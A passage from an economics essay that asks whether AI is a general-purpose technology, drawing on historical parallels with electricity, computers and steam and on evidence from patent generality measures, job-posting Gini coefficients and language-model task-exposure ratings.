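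Britain's experience also suggests that electricity was not enough by itself. Parliament set up a national electricity board only in 1926, but British factories then electrified quickly and had roughly caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, far less than the American surge. David and Wright think that American firms had more experience of adapting to high wages and could hire more high-school graduates, who learned new routines easily. Britain's economy also had a harder decade, with an overvalued currency and shrinking export markets. Britain's record and the five-country study, which found no general boost from electric power, suggest that American gains in the 1920s were unusually large.

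### Computers and Solow's paradox

Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers. In 1987, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as Solow's paradox, or the productivity paradox. American labour productivity grew by about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972. Growth then slowed to about 1.3% a year from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996, while firms were buying more and more computers.

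David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, sorts economists' explanations into three groups. The first is that the statistics missed real gains, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour. The second is that people expected too much of computers. The third, which David favours, is that the benefits were real but would come only after a long and costly transition.

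The case for lower expectations rests partly on simple arithmetic. As with capital in general, computers add to growth in proportion to their share of income and their own rate of growth. Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9% of income and grew by 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. Together they added

0.9% × 17 + 0.7% × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points

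to annual growth. Computers were still too small a part of the economy to add much more. David replies that this does not explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed, from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 to almost nothing between 1966 and 1989. He is right, but his own explanation has the same difficulty, since the collapse began before most firms had computers.

David first drew the parallel with electricity in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He estimated that computers had spread through the American economy by the late 1980s about as far as electrification had spread through its factories by the start of the twentieth century. Office and computing machinery's share of the services that firms got from their equipment rose from less than 2% in 1979 to about 14% in 1990. If computers followed the same path as electric motors, Solow was looking for the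 gains too early.

In the 1970s, firms could buy office computers built for a single task, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. In the mid-1980s, firms replaced them with personal computers because personal computers were more flexible and ran software from many suppliers. But each firm had to work out how to fit a general-purpose machine to its own tasks. Many used their new computers as little more than terminals for an existing mainframe, much as factories had attached electric motors to their old shafts.

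Computers could make even writing a letter more complicated. Someone had to choose a format, maintain the equipment, and decide how to store and back up the file. Software companies kept adding features, so employees had to keep learning. David presents this mainly as an illustration, and concedes that it was surely not the average experience and that few organisations measured how long such tasks took. His account makes the delay understandable, but does not show how much of the slowdown this extra work caused.

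Productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, but economists took some time to be sure of it. In January 2000, David reported that most optimists were still waiting to see whether the improvement was temporary. In a January 2003 draft, Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote that to some extent they were "still waiting" for computers to appear in the productivity figures. By the 2005 version, they thought this was finally happening.

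By then, the surge was ending. American labour productivity grew by roughly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about half that over the following decade. In the 2014 paper *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, the economist John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it intensively. This suggests that the exceptional gains from computing had run out.

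The parallel with electricity therefore worked better as an explanation of the delay than as a forecast. David was right that the gains could still come. But Jovanovic and Rousseau expected growth in the first half of the twenty-first century to exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s, and in the two decades after 2004 it was far lower. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that computing would not match electricity, and his view has been more accurate so far.

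### Steam and the longer record

Steam took even longer to affect growth. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates that it added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt improved the engine in the 1760s. Steam fulfilled its potential only after 1850, when high-pressure engines came into use.

Steam's delay seems to have had a different cause from electricity's. According to Devine, American factories that switched from water to steam kept the same shafts and belts and needed much less reorganisation. Steam mainly needed better engines, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the most from electric motors. Both technologies had long delays, but a forecaster who assumed that reorganisation was always the obstacle would have been wrong about steam.

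Steam's effect on annual growth was also modest compared with computing's. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compares steam in Britain from 1780 to 1860 with electricity in the United States from 1899 to 1929 and computing there from 1974 to 2000. He finds that computing's contribution was already relatively large before 1995, and suggests that the real paradox is why economists expected more so soon. This is compatible with Sichel's small figure, because a contribution that was small next to a fall of more than two percentage points in annual productivity growth could still be large by the standards of earlier technologies.

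New technologies now reach most countries sooner than older ones did. In their 2010 paper *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer ones sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

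These adoption lags measure the time until people in a country begin to use a technology, not how long it then takes to spread or raise productivity. A newer technology can arrive sooner yet spread more slowly. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's measure, computing spread through American firms more slowly than electricity had. The shorter lags of recent technologies are therefore only weak evidence that their economic benefits will also come sooner.

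### How much the comparison can support

The apparent similarity between electricity and computing depends heavily on the starting dates. Under the 1% rule, the productivity surge began about 25 years into the electrical era (1894 to 1919) and about 26 years into the computing era (1971 to 1997). If the eras instead start with Edison's power station in 1882 and the election forecast of 1952, the delays are 37 and 45 years. Both sets of dates are defensible and show a delay of decades, but neither gives a reliable figure to apply to another technology.

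The end date of the electrical era is also uncertain. Adoption levelled off in 1929, just as the Great Depression began, so firms and households may have stopped adopting electricity because they were short of money rather than because the market was saturated. But household electrification started rising again a few years later.

Wars, the Depression, changes in immigration and the oil shocks of the 1970s all affected productivity during these years. With only two or three technologies to compare, economists cannot separate the effects of such events from those of the technologies. They also chose these cases with hindsight, so the comparison leaves out technologies that started slowly and then failed.

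David and Wright draw a suitably narrow conclusion. History can show that it is too early to be disappointed with a technology, but not that a productivity surge must come or that the technology will follow the same curve as the electric motor. Slow productivity growth in AI's early years could therefore mean that most companies are still using new technology with old procedures, as the Taftville mill was in 1895, or that there is little to gain from AI.

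## What patents show

Patents are among the earliest evidence on a new technology, because inventors file them years before any effect could appear in productivity statistics. AI qualifies as a general-purpose technology by the usual patent measures, but those measures are a weak test. Nanotechnology scores as more general than computing on them, and two economists who used similar measures concluded that electricity did not qualify.

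### Turning the criteria into numbers

Economists who study patents mostly use the codes the patent office assigns to classify each invention by field of technology, such as chemistry or electricity, and the list of earlier patents that each patent cites. Applicants must disclose relevant earlier inventions, but the patent examiner has the final say on what is cited. A citation therefore shows that two inventions are technically related, but not that the later inventor learned from the earlier one.

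Researchers use patents to measure each of the three criteria. They measure improvement by growth in the number of patents, assuming that a technology with room to improve attracts more and more inventors. They measure pervasiveness by how many different fields later cite the technology's patents. They measure innovation spawning by co-classification, meaning how often a patent belongs to several fields. For example, a patent on a neural network that guides a welding robot could have codes for both computing and metalworking. Some researchers also count patents outside the field that cite patents within it.

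The usual measure of how widely citations are spread is the generality index. If sⱼ is the share of a patent's citations that come from field j, then

generality = 1 − Σ sⱼ².

If ten later patents cite an invention, seven from one field and one from each of three others, the squared shares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The index is one minus their sum, or 0.48. If the citations were split evenly among the four fields, the index would be 0.75. A patent cited from only one field scores 0.

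The maximum score depends on how many fields the patent office divides technology into. It is 0.75 with four fields, 0.89 with nine and 0.99 with 136, so a score of 0.9 would be unremarkable with 136 fields but impossible with nine.

The index is also too low for patents with few citations, since two citations cannot come from more than two fields. *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (Hall and Trajtenberg, 2004) corrects for this by multiplying the index by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology.) The correction raises the score in the example from 0.48 to 0.53. But the corrected index is still unreliable for patents with few citations, because it gives a perfect 1 to a patent with just two citations from two different fields.

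### Would computing and electricity pass?

Hall and Trajtenberg wanted to know whether general-purpose technologies can be recognised in patent data. They selected the 780 most cited of about three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. These patents, one in every 3,700, received one in every hundred citations.

Individual measures gave contradictory results. The most general of the 780 patents were mostly in chemistry, partly because the US patent classification system divided what was essentially one large area of chemistry into many classes, so citations between neighbouring classes looked like citations from different fields. The fastest-growing classes were mostly in computing and data processing. Hall and Trajtenberg also expected a general-purpose technology's patents to be cited slowly, because users need time to adapt to it. But the patents with the longest citation delays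 typically came from older, slow-moving fields such as packaging.

They therefore looked for patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on all three of these measures: generality, the generality of the patents that cited them, and the growth of their patent class over the next five years. Twenty patents qualified, and 18 of them were in information and communication technology. Seven covered object-oriented or windows-based software, four covered internet commerce and communication, and only one covered semiconductor manufacturing.

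Hall and Trajtenberg called this a "qualified success", which seems fair. The combined test picked out computing, which most economists would have named as the general-purpose technology of the 1980s and 1990s. But fast growth was one of the requirements, and the fastest-growing patent classes were mostly in computing, so the test was likely to select computing patents.

The test is also poor at finding where a technology began. One of the twenty patents dates from 1983, and its owners later accused companies including Microsoft and Apple of infringing it. It came to matter for internet commerce, but its inventor probably did not have that use in mind. Hall and Trajtenberg therefore treat the twenty patents as symptoms of a general-purpose technology's spread rather than its source.

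Electricity did worse on similar citation measures. In 2004, the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied them to patents held by publicly traded American companies in the 1920s and rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. This result casts doubt on the method, because economists derived the criteria for a general-purpose technology partly from electricity.

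Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, argues that citations may be an unreliable measure of how inventors used older patents. Computerised citation records begin only in the mid-1970s, so researchers studying the use of a 1920s patent must rely largely on citations made half a century later. This works only if direct citations fully capture the knowledge in a patent and citation habits stay stable for decades. By the 1970s, inventors may have taken the basic principles of electric motors for granted and had no reason to cite the original patents.

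Petralia therefore measured growth, range of use and complementarity from patents of the time, without later citations. Electrical and electronic inventions rose from about 1% of US patents in 1850 to almost 10% in 1930, and electricity met all three criteria. Petralia also matched patents to the counties where their inventors or owners lived. Between 1860 and 1930, income per person and wages rose more in counties where electrical invention spread. Petralia controlled for influences such as mineral deposits and the number of post offices, but inventors may still have preferred counties that were prospering for other reasons.

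Petralia's result makes it more likely that Moser and Nicholas's method was at fault than that economists were wrong about electricity. The result is not fully independent evidence, though. If researchers judge a measure partly by whether it classifies electricity as general-purpose, they cannot then use that classification to prove that electricity is general-purpose. They can still apply the measure to AI if it also excludes technologies that are not general-purpose.

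*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007), another reply to Moser and Nicholas, uses Swedish industrial data instead of patents to test whether electrification and energy productivity moved together over the long run. It reports a clear effect in broad branches of industry that used electricity for several purposes. This is good evidence that electricity mattered to those industries, but it does not show whether electricity led to inventions in other fields, which is what the patent measures are meant to capture.

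In a later version of the work, published in 2020, Petralia found that electricity passed the test, as did computing and communications as a single category. According to Hötte and colleagues, Petralia also found that each broad category contained both stagnant and dynamic inventions. A technology as spread out as AI may therefore need to be defined by combining narrower groups of patents.

### Four definitions of AI

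Hötte and colleagues applied measures of this kind to their four sets of US AI patents, each based on a different method of deciding which patents count:

- **Keywords.** This method searches patent texts for a list of more than forty terms that Cockburn and colleagues compiled. Four of the terms (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) are enough to find most of the patents.
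- **Science citations.** A patent counts if it cites at least one scientific paper in the AI branch of computer science.
- **WIPO.** The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, combines keywords with classification codes for particular technologies.
- **USPTO.** The US Patent and Trademark Office trained a machine learning model to recognise eight components of AI, including vision, speech and specialised hardware. It also picks up many inventions that merely apply AI.

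The keyword set is the smallest, followed by the WIPO set (159,000 patents), the science set (178,000) and the USPTO set. Only 1.37% of the patents appear in all four sets, partly because the keyword set is so small. Even if the other three sets contained every keyword patent, the overlap could not exceed about 7%. But the actual overlap of 10,062 patents is less than a fifth of the keyword set, so the methods also differ in what they classify as AI.

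All four sets passed, but Hötte and colleagues also calculated the same measures for other groups of patents, which makes it possible to judge how demanding the test is:

| | Keywords | Science | WIPO | USPTO | All US patents | Computing | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth, 1990–2019 | 12% | 15% | 14% | 13% | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| Average annual growth, 2010–2019 | 21% | 11% | 18% | 12% | 8% | 12% | −2% |
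| Generality index (maximum 0.89) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Broad fields per patent | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2.48 |

Growth is the strongest patent evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology. By every definition, AI patents grew more than twice as fast as US patents in general over the three decades. AI's share of US patents rose from 1–2% in the 1990s to between 3% and 17% in 2019, depending on the definition. By the broadest definition, AI's share rose more in under thirty years than the share of electrical inventions had in eighty.

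AI patents did not grow significantly faster than computing patents. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* notes that researchers disagree about whether AI is a new technological paradigm or a radical change within computing and communications. On the second view, some of AI's growth continues the growth of computing.

Estimates of how fast AI patenting grew in the most recent decade depend on how an AI patent is defined. Between 2010 and 2019, the number granted each year grew almost fivefold by the keyword method and fourfold by WIPO's, but only about doubled by the other two. The keyword method shows a boom in AI invention, while the science-citation method shows that growth had slowed since the 1990s.

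The generality scores look high, but the score for all US patents is higher. This is because Hötte and colleagues calculate the index for a whole set of patents at once, so a varied set of narrow inventions can score high. For example, if four patents are each cited from a single field, and the field is different for each patent, then each patent scores 0 by itself but the set scores 0.75.

To avoid this problem, Hötte and colleagues also counted how many fields cite the average patent. By this measure, AI patents in all four sets are more general than the average US patent, which is better evidence of wide use in later inventions. However, computing patents are less general than average. They are cited by an average of 1.00 other broad fields, compared with 1.27 for all patents and 2.36 for nanotechnology patents.

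AI patents are close to average on co-classification, the number of technology fields a patent belongs to. The average US patent belongs to 1.36 broad fields. The keyword and science sets are slightly above that figure, the WIPO set equals it and the USPTO set is below it. With finer classifications, the USPTO set is still below average and the other three are slightly above it. Nanotechnology is again far ahead, although Hötte and colleagues warn that such comparisons are difficult because classification codes differ in how many areas they cover.

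Computing stands out only for growth, even though nearly every economist who uses the concept of a general-purpose technology counts computing as one. One likely reason is that most of its users do not patent anything related to it. A bank that computerises its accounts, for example, changes how it works without citing any computing patents. Because the test does not reliably separate general-purpose technologies from others, AI's scores, whether good or middling, are only weak evidence of whether it is one.

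AI does not stand out on two other measures either. If AI led to more invention elsewhere, one would expect rapid growth in patents that cite AI but are not AI patents themselves. In the 2010s, these grew by 6% to 10% a year, depending on the definition, close to the 8% for all US patents. AI patents also take about as long to be cited as other patents do. For those granted between 2000 and 2009, the average delay was 9.1 to 9.9 years, compared with 9.2 years for patents in general.

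The keyword set scores highest on generality by every measure, and Hötte and colleagues suggest that it may be the best set for studying AI as a general-purpose technology. But some of AI's apparent generality in this set could come from industrial robots that involve little or no machine learning. "Robot" is one of the set's main search terms, the robot maker Fanuc is among its top patent holders, and 31% of its patents fall in the category that includes manufacturing processes, compared with 4% to 11% in the other sets.

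The USPTO set has a different weakness. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 40.5% of the patents that the office's model labelled as AI were AI patents, and that the model identified only 37.5% of the true ones. If those figures also apply to the version that Hötte and colleagues used, most patents in this set, the largest, were not about AI, which could explain why it has the lowest generality.

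Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the same labelled examples. In their tests, 97% of the patents it labelled as AI were AI patents, and it found 91% of all the AI patents. The tests used examples held back from the same collection, which probably contains fewer borderline cases than patents at large, so the model may be less accurate in practice. Even so, the patents that only the new model identified had closer citation links to undisputed AI patents than those that only the office's model identified.

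### Who invents, and where

The theory predicts that industries that apply a general-purpose technology will build their own inventions on it. However, most AI patents up to 2019 were associated with computer manufacturing, with shares of 68% to 84% across the four sets of patents that Hötte and colleagues compared. IBM and Microsoft were the two largest patent holders in each set. The four largest holders together had only 12% to 18% of company-owned patents, though, and this concentration did not rise over the three decades.

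Researchers have looked directly for AI's influence on robotics, one of the fields that apply it. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* sorts patents worldwide into core AI, traditional robots and robots with built-in AI. Patents on robots with AI accelerated sharply from the early 2010s, while patents on traditional robots rose more gradually. This is what one would expect if better AI made robotics research more worthwhile.

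In China, patents on core AI and on robots with AI followed a common long-run trend, but in the United States the link was weak. China's government coordinates companies and research institutions in both fields, so the common trend there could reflect public policy rather than one technology stimulating the other. In the United States, AI could still have stimulated robotics despite the weak link, because robot makers can use AI that other companies or countries have developed.

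Fang and colleagues have more recent data, which run through 2023. They classify 21.2% of patents granted in the United States that year as AI, and 20.5% in China, up from 15% and 3% in 2014. Planning was the largest AI category in both countries, at about 14% of all patents, well ahead of machine learning. These figures therefore cover much more than the systems behind chatbots.

In both the United States and China, AI invention spread beyond the ten places in each country with the most early AI patents. In the United States, the share of new AI patents from other places rose from about 28% around 1980 to 48% in 2010, then levelled off at nearly 50%. In China, it roughly doubled from about 13% to 26% and was still rising at the end of the period. In both countries, AI patents were more geographically concentrated than other patents.

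This concentration is weak evidence against AI being general-purpose, because it reflects where the owners of AI patents are based more than who uses AI. If hospitals, farms and factories were all inventing new uses for AI, one would expect its patents to spread towards the places where those users are. But Fang and colleagues locate each patent by its owner's address, so a large company's patents may appear at its headquarters even if its researchers work elsewhere, which exaggerates the concentration. A technology can also spread widely among users while a few places do most of the inventing, as with semiconductors.

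There is less patent evidence on generative AI specifically. Calvino and colleagues cite patents in more than twenty areas, which suggest a wide range of possible uses, but the number of areas doesn't show how evenly the patents are spread among them. If one of twenty areas had 81% of the patents and the others had 1% each, the generality formula would give 0.34, compared with 0.95 for an even split.

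### Use, delay and secrecy

Patents are an imperfect measure of pervasiveness because they record inventions rather than use. Patent data can understate AI's reach by leaving out ordinary users, such as a law firm whose staff all draft contracts with a chatbot but which may never file a patent. It can also overstate AI's reach by including ideas that led nowhere, such as a patented AI product that nobody buys. Hall and Trajtenberg report that almost half of all patents receive at most one citation. Job postings, which are also used to identify general-purpose technologies, come closer to measuring use because they show which employers want people with AI skills.

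Citation delays are a particular problem for studying generative AI. Hall and Trajtenberg estimated that just over half of a patent's citations arrive within six years of the application. Hötte and colleagues found that delays, measured from the date of grant, averaged nearly a decade for patents from the 2000s. By either estimate, patents filed after the release of ChatGPT have yet to receive most of their citations. Occasionally the wait is much longer. A computer architecture patent that Siemens applied for in 1976 had essentially no citations until it expired in 1994, then gained more than 200.

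Recent patents can also look less general than they will prove to be, because they have had less time to attract citations from distant fields. Generality fell for two of the four AI sets towards 2019, but Hötte and colleagues warn against reading this as a real decline. Measures that do not use later citations, like Petralia's, avoid this problem. They show which fields an invention combined when the patent was filed, but not whether anyone later built on it.

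Companies also file more or fewer patents for reasons unrelated to technical progress. After the mid-1980s, some large American semiconductor companies built up patent portfolios to fend off lawsuits and negotiate with rivals. In China, subsidies and official targets have encouraged patenting, so high counts may partly reflect weak inventions. Fang and colleagues tested this by examining how share prices moved when companies received patents. Investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents in both countries, which suggests that Chinese AI patents are not merely a way to collect subsidies, at least for companies listed on the stock market.

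The most detailed test of whether AI is general-purpose, by Hötte and colleagues, uses only patents granted in the United States, so it misses any invention that a Chinese company patented only in China. As a result, Chinese applicants account for only 1% to 2% of the AI patents in the study. By Fang and colleagues' count, China granted about 183,000 AI patents in 2023, compared with about 48,000 in the United States.

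Much AI work is never patented. Companies can protect software through copyright or keep their methods secret, and many rely on being ahead of competitors. Data is not patented either, and Hötte and colleagues list it among the parts of AI that their measures miss. These omissions matter more for a chatbot than for an industrial robot, because a chatbot's quality depends heavily on its training data and on methods that developers may not disclose.

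Patent counts can suggest that a technology is losing momentum even as it advances quickly, as happened with language AI. According to Fang and colleagues, the number of US patents on natural language processing, the field that includes chatbots, rose to 7,930 in 2020 and then declined moderately through 2023. During that decline, large language models improved rapidly and reached the general public. The decline was not specific to language, since US patenting fell overall after 2020, and patents granted in 2023 often describe work from several years before.

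## What job postings and task ratings show

Employers usually advertise for people with new skills before those people's inventions receive patents. Judged by job postings from 2010 to 2019, machine learning was among the technologies of its time most likely to be general-purpose. The most cited evidence on generative AI consists of ratings of how many job tasks it could speed up. These ratings estimate how pervasive AI could become, not how far it has spread, and they vary widely depending on which AI model does the rating.

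### Four measures from job postings

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, tried to classify technologies while they were still spreading. They used 202 million American job postings that the data company Burning Glass collected from online job boards between January 2010 and October 2019. They took their candidate technologies from the "hype cycle", a list of emerging technologies that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. Twenty-one of these technologies also appeared as skills in the postings, including machine learning, robotics, blockchain and the gene-editing method CRISPR. Gartner's list includes technologies that later faded, so this approach partly avoids studying only successes.

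Goldfarb and colleagues measure a technology's pervasiveness by how evenly the job postings that mention it are spread across industries. They measure improvement by the number of research postings that mention it and the share of its postings that are for research. They measure innovation spawning by how evenly those research postings are spread across industries.

Both measures of spread are Gini coefficients, which economists normally use for income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of postings in industry i, n the number of industries and x̄ the average per industry, then

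G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Suppose four industries of equal size have 70, 10, 10 and 10 postings that mention a technology. Three pairs of industries differ by 60, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 360. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 25 = 800 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45. An even split would give 0, and putting all the postings in one industry would give 0.75, the maximum for four industries. A low Gini coefficient therefore means wide use, unlike the generality index for patents, on which a high score means wide influence.

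The Gini coefficient also counts industries that do not use the technology. If four industries have 25 postings each, the generality formula gives 0.75 and the Gini coefficient is 0. Adding four industries with no postings leaves generality at 0.75 but raises the Gini coefficient to 0.5. This makes the Gini coefficient a better measure of pervasiveness, because a technology that half of all industries do not use is not pervasive.

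The measures of improvement are less convincing. Many scientists use microscopes without making microscopes better, and the same may be true of researchers who use machine learning. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore treat research postings as a necessary but not sufficient sign of improvement. They count a posting as research if it asks for skills in research methodology or in laboratory, medical or clinical research. This definition probably suits biology better than software, since an engineer who designs new learning algorithms may need none of those skills.

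### How machine learning ranked

Goldfarb and colleagues found that six of the technologies often appeared in the same postings: machine learning, data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence and natural language processing. They let machine learning stand for all six, which left 16 technologies to rank. The results for eight of them were:

| | Gini, all postings, 2010 | Gini, all postings, 2019 | Research postings, 2019 | Research share, 2019 | Gini, research postings, 2019 |
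|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.78 | 0.65 | 19,772 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Cloud computing | 0.68 | 0.62 | 11,274 | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Robotics | 0.72 | 0.57 | 6,405 | 6.1% | 0.64 |
| Telecommunications | 0.56 | 0.55 | 6,354 | 1.6% | 0.74 |
| CRISPR | no postings | 0.95 | 2,609 | 71.1% | 0.90 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.90 | 0.90 | 441 | 40.8% | 0.94 |
| Service-oriented architecture | 0.66 | 0.63 | 348 | 1.3% | 0.91 |
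| Web 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 137 | 3.8% | 0.98 |

Machine learning ranked first for the number of research postings and for their spread across industries, fourth for the share of its postings that were for research, and fifth for the spread of all its postings across industries. No other technology was in the top five on all four measures. Service-oriented architecture, a way of building business software from separate services, was slightly more widespread than machine learning but hardly appeared in research postings. Nanotechnology scores as highly general in patent data but was near the bottom for spread across industries, so a technology can contribute to inventions in many fields even when few industries hire for it.

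The high ranking applies to the whole group of data skills, not just machine learning. Business intelligence, which mostly means reporting on a company's own data, was the most widespread of all, with a Gini coefficient of 0.42. Its coefficient was already 0.48 in 2010, before the machine learning boom, so part of the group's breadth comes from ordinary data analysis rather than AI.

The same exercise would not have picked out machine learning in 2010. Only 7,255 postings mentioned it that year, compared with 152,002 in the first ten months of 2019. It was less widespread then than Web 2.0, a term for interactive websites that employers later largely stopped using. The commercial potential of deep learning became clear only in 2012, after a breakthrough in an image-recognition contest. By the time machine learning ranked high, economists were already suggesting that it was a general-purpose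 technology, so the postings supported an existing idea and did not give early warning.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their measures with patents, using a version of Petralia's method, which needs no later citations. Technologies with more research postings and a wider spread across industries had more patents and covered more patent classes. The measures also helped predict the number of patents five years later, after allowing for earlier patent counts. But only one of the four, the spread of research postings, helped predict how many classes those patents would cover.

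This comparison is fairly weak support for the method. Patent measures are a poor test of whether a technology is general-purpose. Goldfarb and colleagues also compared only 20 technologies, leaving out polymer science because its search term was too vague to find its patents. They counted each of the ten years of data on a technology as a separate observation, although a technology that is widespread one year is usually widespread the next. Their statistical tests do not account for this, so the results are probably less certain than they appear.

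The larger limitation is that the ranking has no threshold for what counts as general-purpose. Machine learning could rank first in a decade that had no general-purpose technologies, or rank fifth and still be one if the decade had five. Goldfarb and colleagues' closest benchmark is telecommunications, which other studies classify as general-purpose. Machine learning's research postings were more widely spread in 2019 (0.60) than those for telecommunications were in 2010 (0.67), since a lower score means a wider spread. But telecommunications was probably the more mature technology, and there is no agreed list of the decade's general-purpose technologies to check the ranking against.

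### Job postings since ChatGPT

More recent postings show that demand for AI skills is growing quickly but remains concentrated. Baily and colleagues report that 31% of postings in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, mentioned AI or related skills in May 2026, up from 10% in 2021. The average for all sectors was 7%. These figures come from Lightcast, the successor to Burning Glass.

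Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a similar share in Indeed's own postings. AI-related terms appeared in 5.7% of US postings in May 2026, up from 4.9% at the end of February (Indeed Hiring Lab, *US Labor Market Trends*, 2026) and well above the previous peak of 3.3% in 2022. Indeed Hiring Lab also found that postings mentioning AI were outpacing the overall trend in fields outside technology, including human resources, marketing, banking and accounting, though only 6% of accounting postings mentioned it.

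Part of the rise may come from changes in what counts as an AI skill. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), Lightcast counts a posting if it lists at least one AI-related skill, and it updates its list of skills every year. The list includes AI ethics and governance, so a posting for a lawyer to write a company's AI policy could count.

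Postings are probably a worse guide to the spread of generative AI than they were to that of machine learning. A company that wanted to forecast its sales with machine learning usually had to hire a specialist, but its existing staff can use a chatbot. Employers also stop listing a skill once they take it for granted, as they have with using the internet. The 7% figure therefore does not measure the share of jobs in which people use AI. It could also overstate real demand, because employers may mention AI to look modern or never fill the job.

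### Rating what AI could do

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, studied the content of jobs instead of what employers advertise. The title is a pun on general-purpose technologies and generative pre-trained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. They used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into 19,265 tasks. They counted a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse.

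Human raters and the language model GPT-4 each sorted tasks into three groups. Some tasks were not exposed. Others were directly exposed, meaning that a chatbot alone would save enough time. The rest were exposed only if someone built additional software around the model, such as a tool that searches a law firm's documents. Eloundou and colleagues then calculated three scores for each occupation:

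α = share directly exposed

β = α + ½ × share exposed only with additional software

ζ = α + share exposed only with additional software

If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two directly exposed and four exposed only with additional software, α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and ζ is 0.6.

About 15% of all tasks were directly exposed. With additional software, the share rose to 47% according to the human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. The results depend heavily on how the score counts additional software. In the version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024, 1.8% of jobs had more than half their tasks affected by language models alone, compared with 46% when current and likely future software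 was included.

Exposure was also uneven. By the β score, no workers in occupations that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, had more than half their tasks exposed. In occupations that typically need a bachelor's degree, 34.5% of workers did.

Eloundou and colleagues concluded that language models meet all three criteria for a general-purpose technology. Their ratings are reasonable evidence that language models could be pervasive, at least in office work. As evidence that the models spawn innovation, the researchers cited the large gap between α and ζ, which they took to show how much additional software could achieve. But that gap reflects what raters thought developers could build, not whether companies were building it.

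### Exposure is not diffusion

Eloundou and colleagues say they make no predictions about when people will adopt language models. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions that uses their ratings, stresses that the β score does not record workers completing tasks with AI. In the logistic curve of diffusion, exposure roughly indicates the ceiling, K, but not how fast use will approach it. Similarly, electric motors could have powered nearly every factory machine long before they did.

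Exposure could be too high even as an estimate of the upper limit. The definition leaves out the cost of using AI, and a task can count as exposed even if the law requires a person to do it. Raters found it hard to classify meetings and negotiations, where AI could help only if several people changed their habits. They also had trouble with tasks like making reservations, which older software already handles.

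The exposure estimates could also be too low, because the definition ignores time savings of less than half and the ratings date from 2023. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that researchers and policymakers still use the 2023 scores although models have improved a great deal. The scores also describe American jobs, so researchers in Denmark, for example, could use them only for occupations that matched the American categories.

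### When the raters disagree

In the original ratings, humans and GPT-4 agreed on whether tasks were directly exposed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. They gave the same answer for 80.8% of tasks, but because each rated only about 15% as directly exposed, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. The published figures imply that both rated the same task as directly exposed in only about 5% of cases. They agreed much better on the broadest score, ζ, giving the same answer for 82.1% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

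Even among newer models, estimates of overall exposure differ widely. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same tasks, with Eloundou and colleagues' instructions, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. All three models came out in 2025, so progress in AI cannot explain most of the gap.

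Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, which summarises the study, reports that one model rated 3% of occupations as highly exposed and another rated 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower. The choice of model also changed estimates of how AI affects employment. Yin and colleagues found a significant negative effect at county level using one model's ratings, and a positive but not statistically significant effect using another's.

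Yin and colleagues object to the method because it uses AI to measure the reach of AI. The disagreements are also largest where judgement matters most. According to Lund and colleagues, they were concentrated in supervisory jobs and in jobs that combine mental and physical work.

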